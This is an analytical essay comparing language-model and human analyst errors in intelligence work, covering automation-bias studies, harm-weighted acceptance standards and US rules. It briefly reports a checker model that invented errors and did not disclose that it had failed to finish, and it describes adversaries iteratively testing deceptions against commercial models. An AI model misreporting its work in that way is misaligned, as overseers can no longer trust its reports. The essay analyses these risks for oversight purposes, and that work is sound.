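Adversaries have exploited systematic errors in people too. In the early 1970s, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the long-range aircraft or missiles to counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This assumption became known as "the Concept". Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely in the spring of 1973, when others feared an attack, and he was right.

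By then, Egypt and Syria were planning a war, and they hid their preparations with a deception that fit the Concept. Egypt had held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, so when it massed troops there in the autumn, Israeli analysts could explain the buildup as another exercise. Israel was counting on about 48 hours' warning, but a source in Egypt warned the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, only the night before the attack on 6 October. The war killed 2,812 Israeli soldiers, and a commission of inquiry found Zeira negligent.

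The error was systematic, because analysts explained away one sign of attack after another for the same reason. But some generals, including the chief of staff, David Elazar, were worried enough to prepare, and an armoured brigade reached the Golan Heights in time to help hold off the Syrians. If the analysts and generals had all relied on the same language model for their view of Egypt, fewer of them might have doubted it.

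Egypt also had no way to test its deception in private. Every exercise cost money and might have provoked Israel to mobilise, and Egypt could only guess how Israeli analysts interpreted it. A government that wants to deceive a commercial model can test its deception on the model, read the model's conclusions and try again a minute later. This is a good reason to think that a model's systematic errors are more dangerous than an analyst's at the same error rate, even though Egypt's deception succeeded without this advantage.

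### When systematic errors can be corrected

Defenders of models reply that systematic errors are easier to measure, predict and correct than random ones. Suppose a model reads 1,000 manifests. It gets 80 per cent of the 50 handwritten ones wrong and 1 per cent of the 950 printed ones, so it makes about 50 errors, an error rate of 5 per cent. If the agency gives the handwritten manifests to analysts who misread 5 per cent of them, the total falls to about 12 errors. If the 50 errors had been spread randomly across all the manifests, the analysts would have needed to reread most of them to get the same reduction.

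Changing a model may also be easier than changing people. Allen and Peterson point out that human biases come from the way people think, which an organisation largely can't control, while a model's biases come from training, which its developers can in principle change. After the 1973 war, Israel set up a unit to argue against the prevailing assessment, a sensible remedy but one that is slow to test. An agency can change a model's instructions in an afternoon and rerun it on last year's files, but it can't retest analysts the same way because they would remember the files. However, an agency that buys its model has to persuade the developer to change the training, and Allen and Peterson leave open whether training can make models more stable without making them less accurate.

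Some corrections don't require knowing the right answer. Allen and Peterson suggest asking the same question in a neutral form and in forms that favour each answer. If the conclusions differ, something other than the evidence is affecting them. An agency could run this test automatically for every important question and also compare answers in English with answers in the local language.

A correction like the one for handwritten manifests works only if the agency can recognise the error-prone cases before it relies on the answers. Handwriting is easy to recognise, but a case that an adversary has designed to look ordinary is much harder to spot. An adversary who notices that one trick has stopped working will also look for another.

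A correction also works only if the model stays the same. When Demos published its results, OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model used in the study. Messing found that newer models reproduce phrases from Chinese state media at much higher rates than older ones, so a correction based on last year's model could be too small for this year's. An agency could keep using one version for years, but adversaries would then have more time to study it.

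Finally, the agency needs feedback on outcomes, but that feedback can be misleading. Every Egyptian exercise that ended without a war seemed to confirm the Concept. Where real outcomes are scarce or an adversary controls what the agency sees, the agency can test a model on invented files with known answers, as Allen and Peterson did. It can also make some of the files deceptive. It would have to keep them secret, because an adversary who obtained them would know which tricks the agency had anticipated.

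## Whether model errors are harder to detect

Testing a model on secret files measures how often it is wrong, but not how many of its errors reviewers will catch before anyone acts on them. The third objection to premise 4 is that reviewers miss a larger share of a model's errors than of an analyst's. If so, even if the model and the analyst made errors at the same rate in their drafts, more errors would remain in the model's finished reports.

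### The undetected error rate

The undetected error rate is the share of judgments that are wrong and also pass review:

$$u = e(1-c)$$

Here $e$ is the error rate and $c$ is the share of errors that review catches.

Suppose analysts err in 8 per cent of items and review catches 70 per cent of their errors. A model errs in only 5 per cent of items, but review catches only 40 per cent of its errors. For every 1,000 items:

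| | Errors in drafts | Errors caught | Errors that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Model | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The model makes fewer errors, but its undetected error rate is 3 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for the analysts. Review would have to catch 52 per cent of the model's errors to lower that rate to 2.4 per cent, because $1 - 2.4/5 = 0.52$.

A model that erred in fewer than 2.4 per cent of items would beat the reviewed analysts in the table even if nobody checked its work. Detection therefore matters most when the model's error rate is close to the analysts'.

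These numbers are invented, and the share of analysts' errors caught in review would be the hardest to replace with real data. The Canadian analysts' 6 per cent error rate covers only the errors left after managers had checked the forecasts, and the published figures don't show how many errors the managers removed.

### Cues that reviewers lose

A manager can't check every sentence of a draft, so they look for signs of trouble. An analyst who is unsure may hedge, skip a step or write a muddled paragraph. The manager may also know that this analyst is careful with sources but tends to exaggerate threats. If a claim looks odd, they can ask the analyst where it came from and notice whether the answer is quick and specific. These cues help with trust calibration, which means relying on a source only as much as its accuracy justifies.

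A language model writes equally smooth prose whether it is right or wrong. If a reviewer questions its claims, the model may fluently defend a false one or abandon a true one. Its errors can also be in details that reviewers rarely check. An analyst who has understood an intercepted call is unlikely to invent its date, so a reviewer used to analysts' drafts has little reason to check the date.

Barnes (2026), a retired CIA officer who taught tradecraft, writes in a review of Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that analysts learn to ask first who wrote something and why, and that with a model there is no "who". A later piece in the journal warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when short of time. Neither piece measures how often this happens. *Augmentation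 or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text makes people less critical, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

Editing into house style also removes many of these cues from analysts' reports. The objection is therefore strongest for the first reviewer, who normally knows the author. A commander several steps away sees a standard report whether an analyst or a model wrote it, as happened with the 2026 report on the Chinese ship.

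### What people believe about a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the researchers chose a mix that the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) answered correctly 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

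On the exam questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at spotting errors. Given a random pair of answers, one right and one wrong, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, is the probability it assigns to its own answer. It was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

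The difference could matter a lot to an agency that has time to check only a fifth of a model's answers. Suppose 5 per cent of the answers are wrong and confidence follows a normal distribution among both right and wrong answers. The fifth with the lowest internal confidence would then contain about half of the errors, compared with about 30 per cent for the fifth that readers trusted least and 20 per cent for a random fifth.

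Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example when a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure". But their own exam answers did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled a model, they were right on 33 per cent of the questions, while the model had been right on 39 per cent.

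The models in the experiment are now old. Analysts also know their subjects far better than the participants did, so the experiment is better evidence about readers who have only the text to judge by, such as an official reading about an unfamiliar country.

### Errors planted in medical advice

Doctors are a closer match for analysts because they are qualified, busy and responsible for the result. Several research teams have planted errors in AI advice and counted how many the doctors caught.

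PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors dealt with the errors inadequately. If that range covers the four drafts, the doctors caught 25 to 35 per cent of the errors. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

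Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the patients.

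Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if the other half were unaffected, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the second group's lack of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice.

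The effect can be even larger with images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

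A real system would presumably be wrong less often than that, which could make its errors harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose the model in the earlier example improves and errs in 3 per cent of items instead of 5, but reviewers relax and catch 10 per cent of its errors instead of 40. Its undetected error rate falls only from 3 to 2.7 per cent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that people also defer more when an output is hard to verify, as intelligence judgments often are.

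*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. It is some evidence, but the notes would also look much the same if the doctors had copied a chatbot that mostly agreed with what they would have written anyway.

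The planted-error experiments show that people miss many of a machine's errors, but not that these errors are harder to detect than a person's, because none of the experiments gave doctors the same mistakes in a colleague's work. Perhaps tired doctors would also have approved a colleague's faulty draft.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and counted those whose titles matched no known work. Some references failed to match even before language models existed, so the researchers attributed only the later increase to the models. They estimate that four collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

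They also estimate that 78.8 per cent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv, a site for papers not yet peer reviewed, passed its moderators. When biology preprints became journal articles, 85.3 per cent of the invented references survived into the published version. An invented reference is about the easiest error to catch, since one search will usually expose it. But moderators weren't meant to audit references, and many journal reviewers probably don't check them either. These errors may therefore survive more because people don't look for them than because fluent prose hides them.

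Closer checking would take time. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-drafted replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the drafts than they would writing replies themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). An agency that adopts a model to save time may be tempted to spend less of it on review.

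### Automation bias in a military task

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The advice was right or wrong at random.

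People with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time when the advice came from the algorithm. Those who knew a little more changed it 25 per cent of the time, and those who knew the most, 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

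Kahn and her co-authors later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were of similar age and education. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted figures were about 8 and 18 per cent. This suggests that military training helps, although the cadets were better at the task to begin with and took the test three years later.

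The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust the bigger problem. That figure is doubtful. The researchers say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, so there was nothing to change.

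The study is unusual in comparing a machine's advice with a person's. The cadets changed their answers after 6.5 per cent of AI recommendations and 6.1 per cent of human ones, and the matched members of the public changed theirs after 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that people are less critical of advice because it comes from a machine. But the advice was only "friend" or "enemy", without fluent prose, and participants could check it against a picture, whereas an analyst reviewing a model's summary of 40 reports would have to reopen the reports to check it.

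### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also change correct judgments into wrong ones. If they do this to a share $f$ of the correct items, the error rate of the finished work becomes

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

In the earlier example, the model errs in 5 per cent of items and review catches 40 per cent of its errors. If reviewers also introduce errors into 3 per cent of its correct items, the finished work has an error rate of about 5.9 per cent, higher than that of the unreviewed drafts. Review adds more errors than it removes here once $f$, the share of correct items that reviewers spoil, exceeds about 2.1 per cent.

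Research on human–AI teams suggests that this is a real danger when the AI is better than the person at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

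In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The pattern matches the earlier analysis, which is reassuring because the two share very few studies.

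*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that giving a language model to half of 50 doctors did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it, so the doctors who had it made little use of its advantage.

Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, though this is only a correlation. If an agency knows which parts of the work the model does badly, it might therefore get more from having analysts do those parts than from having them reread everything the model writes.

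### Whether hidden reasoning is worse in a model

Barnes argues that models can't be trusted with finished intelligence until people can trace their reasoning, because intelligence analysis depends on letting others check the work. Engineers can see which words a model gave weight to but can't fully explain why.

Defenders of models reply that analysts' reasoning is hidden too. Barnes concedes that analysts come to weigh signals unconsciously and sometimes see patterns that aren't there. People can also piece together explanations for their choices afterward. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and mostly preferred those on the right. They said they chose based on quality, and none mentioned position. Similarly, an analyst may cite three sources as the basis for a conclusion but have reached it before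 reading the third.

This argument works against a rule that would exclude every judgment whose origin nobody can trace, since much human judgment would also fail that rule. It gives weaker support to the claim that model and human errors are equally easy to detect. Reviewers need evidence they can check and an author who can point to the weakest part of the argument, both of which an analyst can usually supply. They don't need a faithful record of the analyst's thoughts. A model can supply citations, which help if somebody reads them. But explanations don't reliably make people more critical, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains from AI when it gave explanations, but this might only mean that explanations persuade people to accept right and wrong answers alike.

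Models are easier to test than analysts. An agency can log every request and answer, rerun a question, and try the model on thousands of cases with known answers, which no analyst would tolerate. If several runs disagree, the reviewer has a warning that a single confident draft would not give. The logs also let investigators find every report that relied on a faulty answer.

Rerunning a model doesn't expose an error that it makes every time. A log shows what the analyst asked and what the model answered, but not why the model gave that answer, and usually nobody reads the log until something has gone wrong. Tests on known cases give an average error rate, but they don't identify which new summaries are false. They also don't measure what share of errors reviewers catch. To measure that, an agency could plant errors in drafts by both analysts and models and count how many its reviewers find,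 much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans.

### Using one model to check another

If people miss too many errors, an agency could have a second model read the drafts. This can work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three models from different families rated each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show whether the traffic light or the benchmark figure caused the improvement.

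Models have done badly in other tests. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers deliberately corrupted a table of facts taken from ten documents and asked a model to check it against the originals. The model caught 2 of the 61 errors: one of ten wrong dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It missed all seven wrong descriptions of a study's aim and all 40 cells affected by swapped rows and columns. It also cited page numbers in support of many of the wrong entries.

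In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) also planted errors in documents. Their model found 50 per cent of them when it read one document at a time but only 2.8 per cent in large batches. It listed errors that were not in the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel", and didn't report that it had failed to finish. It found 75 per cent of the absurd insertions but only half of the statements whose meaning the researchers had reversed, which are much more dangerous in an intelligence report. The sample was small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

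Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well one model can check another's work. Models tend to make the same real errors, but the checker may not be prone to the errors a researcher invents. Suppose human reviewers catch 40 per cent of a model's errors, as in the first example, and a second model then catches half of what they missed. The undetected error rate falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent, below the analysts' 2.4 per cent. If the second model is prone to most of the same errors as the first and catches only a tenth of what the reviewers missed, the rate is 2.7 per cent, which is still higher than the analysts' rate.

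Some checks need no judgment and so avoid the problem. Ordinary software can confirm that a cited report exists, that a quotation appears in it and that a date matches the original. Parekh and colleagues recommend this kind of mechanical check for every error a model flags. It would catch every invented source, but not a misreading of a real one.

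## Setting an acceptance standard for a particular task

Some errors will get through whatever checks an agency adds, so an agency choosing between analysts and a model has to decide which errors it would rather accept. Because some errors do far more harm than others, estimating the harm each option would do on a particular task is a better guide than counting errors.

### Counting harm instead of errors

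Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and someone has to pick out the 20 important ones and pass them on. Missing an important report does 50 units of harm. A false alarm does 1 unit, perhaps the ten minutes a colleague wastes reading the report. Analysts miss 20 per cent of the important reports and raise false alarms on 5 per cent of the rest. A model misses 10 per cent and raises false alarms on 12 per cent.

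| | Important reports missed | False alarms | Total errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 4 | 49 | 53 | 249 |
| Model | 2 | about 118 | about 120 | about 218 |

The model makes more than twice as many errors as the analysts (12 per cent against 5 per cent) but does less harm. An agency that looked only at the error rates would choose the analysts.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of $N$ reports is important, the expected harm is

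$$H = N\,[\pi\, m\, C_m + (1-\pi)\, f\, C_f]$$

where $m$ is the miss rate, $f$ is the false alarm rate, and $C_m$ and $C_f$ are the harm done by one miss and one false alarm. The two options do equal harm when

$$\frac{C_m}{C_f} = \frac{(1-\pi)(f_{\text{model}} - f_{\text{analysts}})}{\pi\,(m_{\text{analysts}} - m_{\text{model}})} = \frac{0.98 \times 0.07}{0.02 \times 0.10} \approx 34$$

If a miss does less harm than about 34 false alarms, the analysts are the better choice.

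The figure of 50 expresses how much officials mind missing an important report, so no experiment can supply it. They only need to agree on whether it is above or below 34. At ten minutes per false alarm, they are deciding whether finding one more important report is worth nearly six hours of reading. They should decide before they see any test results, or someone who already favours the model could pick the figure that makes it win.

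The break-even ratio also depends on the share of reports that are important. If only 10 of the 1,000 were important, it would rise to about 69, and at a ratio of 50 the analysts would do less harm than the model. A model with the same miss and false alarm rates could therefore suit a desk covering a war but not one where little is happening.

The analysts and the model should also know before the test how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, any report with more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2 per cent) of being important is worth passing on. Analysts who usually pass on only what looks clearly important might do much better once told this, and so might a model instructed only to "flag important reports".

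### How clustering and review change the result

The formula treats each miss as a separate harm. Suppose that all 20 important reports concern preparations for a single attack. If the analysts' misses are independent, they will almost never miss all 20. A model with a systematic fault might find every report in nine out of ten such cases and none in the other, which also gives a miss rate of 10 per cent. If missing all 20 reports does $X$ units of harm on top of the 50 for each missed report, the model's expected harm is about $218 + 0.1X$. The analysts are then the better choice once $X$ exceeds about 314, the equivalent of six or seven missed reports, and a surprise attack would presumably do more harm than that.

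The model's lead is also small enough for an adversary to remove. Someone who learns which reports the model tends to overlook could disguise others to resemble them, and the two options would do equal harm if this raised the model's miss rate from 10 to just over 13 per cent.

Review can reverse the ranking of analysts and model even if it works equally well for both. Suppose a second reader checks the rejected reports and catches half of the misses, whoever made them. The analysts' harm falls to 149 and the model's to about 168, because the review reduces only misses, where the model was better, and not false alarms, where it was worse. If the reader caught only one in five of the analysts' misses and none of the model's, the analysts' harm would still be lower, at 209 compared with 218.

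The colleague who receives the flagged reports may also have more trouble with the model's than with the analysts'. The analysts pass on 65 reports, of which 16 are important, while the model passes on about 136, of which 18 are important. If the colleague, tired by the extra false alarms, discards just one of those 18, the loss is 50 units, which is more than the model's lead of 31.

An agency could also have both the analysts and the model sort the reports, and pass on anything that either flags. If their errors are unrelated, together they will miss 0.4 reports on average and raise about 161 false alarms, for a harm of about 181, which is better than either alone. But if the model misses only reports that the analysts also miss, the harm is about 261, which is worse than either alone. The agency therefore needs to measure how often they miss the same reports before it pays for both.

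### Choosing the baseline

The fairest baseline for sorting incoming reports is the error rate of whoever sorts them now. If that is a junior analyst working alone and in a hurry, it makes little sense to hold the model to the standard of a senior specialist with an hour for each report. An average error rate is informative because the desk makes thousands of similar decisions and most errors do little harm. The agency should still report misses and false alarms separately, and break them down by language, subject and type of source, since the average could be good even if misses were concentrated in one category.

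For routine forecasts, the baseline should be the reviewed product, as it was for the Canadian analysts, and the model's forecasts should go through the same review. Averages are informative for a unit that makes hundreds of forecasts a year, but it is hard to choose a single ratio for weighing missed events against false alarms, because one reader may be deciding whether to evacuate an embassy and another whether to postpone a visit.

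The Brier score turns out to handle this well. Suppose that a false alarm costs a reader $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$. That reader should act whenever the forecast probability $p$ exceeds $c$. If readers' values of $c$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average harm is

$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

if the event happens, and

$$\int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

if it doesn't. Each is half of the forecast's squared error, so the forecaster with the lower Brier score does less harm to such a group of readers on average. If nearly all the readers fear misses far more than false alarms, the score is a worse guide, because what matters to them is whether a forecast of 2 per cent should have been 10.

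When a single warning could lead to the use of force, the baseline should be the most demanding one, the best procedure available. That is probably an experienced analyst who uses a model to search the files, reads the originals and submits the result for review. If tests show that analysts do this work better without a model, the baseline should exclude it. Making fewer errors than a junior analyst would not be a good reason to let a model work alone.

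An average error rate is a poor guide to whether such a warning is right. Commanders see the alarming reports, which are wrong much more often than average. In the earlier example of 100,000 cargo manifests, the model was wrong about only 1 per cent of ships, but it raised 999 false alarms and found 90 guilty ships, so any one alarm had about an 8 per cent chance of being right. If boarding an innocent ship does 20 times as much harm as letting a guilty one pass, boarding makes sense only when the probability of guilt exceeds 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

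The acceptance standard for a warning should therefore consist mostly of checks on the individual report. Somebody should read the original intercept, and a second analyst should judge the same evidence without seeing the model's answer. The commander should also know that a model was involved. In the 2026 case of the Chinese ship, officials learnt this only during their last-minute check, according to Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency relaying CNN's story. Taking an hour to reread an intercept does less harm than boarding the wrong ship.

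### A trial with both working in parallel

The parallel test suggested earlier for forecasts would also work for sorting reports and would give an agency most of the numbers it needs. The analysts work as usual, and nobody on the desk sees the model's answers. Both sets of answers go into a dated record that neither side can change afterwards.

Other people then decide which reports were important, or what happened, without knowing who gave which answer. Hiding the source is easy when the answers are flags or probabilities. It is harder with written assessments, because scorers may recognise a model's style, but putting them all into the same template would help.

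In a live trial, the model will sometimes flag something urgent that the analysts have rejected, and an agency can't ignore a real warning for the sake of an experiment. A duty officer who takes no other part in the trial could see the model's flags as soon as the analysts have recorded their own decisions.

Misses are the hardest errors to count, because so few rejected reports are important that a random sample of them will usually contain none. It helps to keep both the analysts' and the model's records, because each can be used to check the other. Suppose that out of 10,000 reports the analysts find 160 important ones, the model finds 180, and 144 are on both lists. The model has found 90 per cent of the reports that the analysts found. If it has also found 90 per cent of all the important reports, there must be 200. The two lists together contain 196, so the analysts and the model have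 missed the same 4. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some reports are difficult for both the analysts and the model, so the scorers should still read a sample of what both rejected.

Some randomly chosen analysts should work with the model during the trial. Their results would show whether analysts and the model perform better together than either does alone, and how often the model's output leads an analyst to abandon a correct judgment.

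At the error rates in the triage example, distinguishing a 10 per cent miss rate from a 20 per cent one would take about 200 important reports, or about 10,000 incoming reports in all. Confirming the model's lead of 31 units per 1,000 reports would take about 100,000 incoming reports if the model's errors and the analysts' are unrelated, because a few more or fewer misses by chance can easily outweigh that lead. In a trial of 1,000 reports, the analysts would appear to do less harm than the model about four times in ten. An agency that can't run a large enough trial should treat a lead of this size as a tie and choose on other grounds, such as price or how badly each option could fail.

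The agency has to repeat the trial whenever the model changes, since an update can fix one kind of error and introduce another. It could first test the updated model on a private set of reports that scorers have already judged, which takes an afternoon, and then run a shorter parallel trial on new reports. The group of analysts also changes as people join and leave, but seldom all at once.

### What US rules require

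US agencies already have to test their AI systems. A federal law amended in December 2025, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*, requires minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including when to retrain or retire them. It also requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk. The common uses it lists are machine translation and object detection and recognition. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention summarising reports or drafting judgments.

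ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agencies' common directive on AI, makes staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge or reject its findings. Agencies must label data that AI has produced or substantially influenced, unless security prevents it, and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance. They must also give at least 30 days' notice before changing an AI system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. At 1,000 reports a day, 30 days would be long enough for a new trial of the miss rate.

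The directive mostly exempts AI that is free to the public and unmodified by any agency. It also relies on a 2024 presidential memorandum and a companion framework, both since withdrawn, so it is unclear how much of the directive still applies. Its risk management framework, the only provision that covers free public chatbots, has the most uncertain status because it was to take its minimum practices from the withdrawn documents.

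The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), since withdrawn, came closest to requiring a human baseline. An agency planning a high-impact use of AI, such as producing finished intelligence by AI alone, had to show that the AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task" than the alternatives. Those alternatives would presumably have included analysts, but an agency could support its case with "qualitative analysis" without measuring anyone's error rate.

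The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced these documents on 5 June. It requires testing and validation, makes commanders and agency heads accountable, and gave officials until 3 September to issue a new policy on governing AI and until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review. It is unclear whether they met those deadlines. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "without failure" under given conditions. This is ordinary engineering language, but applied literally to intelligence analysis it would require perfection, which no human analyst achieves either.

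Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. He expects the agencies to build their own means of verification, including benchmarks and a dedicated test range.

The Pentagon has more specific rules for software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires that it get the same or similar review as human-written code. A person must approve AI's changes to anything critical to safety or security, and teams must record which model and version they used. The instruction sets a human standard for the review process but not for the results.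 Intelligence agencies could usefully copy the rule on recording versions, because without that record nobody can tell which trial results apply to which report.

None of these rules requires an agency to measure how well its analysts do the same task.

### Whether a common standard exists

US intelligence agencies share a testing law, and Directive 203 applies to their analysis whoever or whatever drafts it. ODNI's AI directive, to the extent that it is still in force, adds common rules on labelling and accountability. After the false report about the Chinese ship, Hindustan Times relayed a claim by intelligence experts, first reported by CNN, that the United States has no single set of standards for verifying what AI tools produce. That claim is too strong if it means that the agencies have no common rules. However, the directives may not have covered the analyst who wrote the false report,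 because that analyst worked for a military command.

The claim that no standard exists seems right if "standard" means a common method for checking whether a particular answer is true, or a common pass mark. In March 2026, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported that ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards. The White House is unlikely to have ordered standard testing methods in June if satisfactory ones already existed, and the Air Force unit writing for Air University was still asking how anyone could verify a model's compliance with Directive 203. A classified standard may exist, but if so, it did not reach the people who most needed it.

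### British and allied guidance

Britain's defence ministry uses five principles it published in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They are more general than the US rules and set no error rate for people or machines.

SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint study by an American and an Australian think tank, found that managers in both countries had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarising documents, partly because they doubted that it added much to the work of highly trained analysts. The study doesn't report any measurements to support that doubt. It recommends that the two countries agree on analytic standards for AI and exchange test results, which would help small agencies that see too few important reports to run their own trials.

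The study also suggests that AI could save effort in reviewing analysts' drafts, where several people now check the same work. An agency should measure what those reviewers catch before removing any of them. In the triage example, adding a second reader who caught half of the misses reduced harm more than replacing the analysts with the model did.
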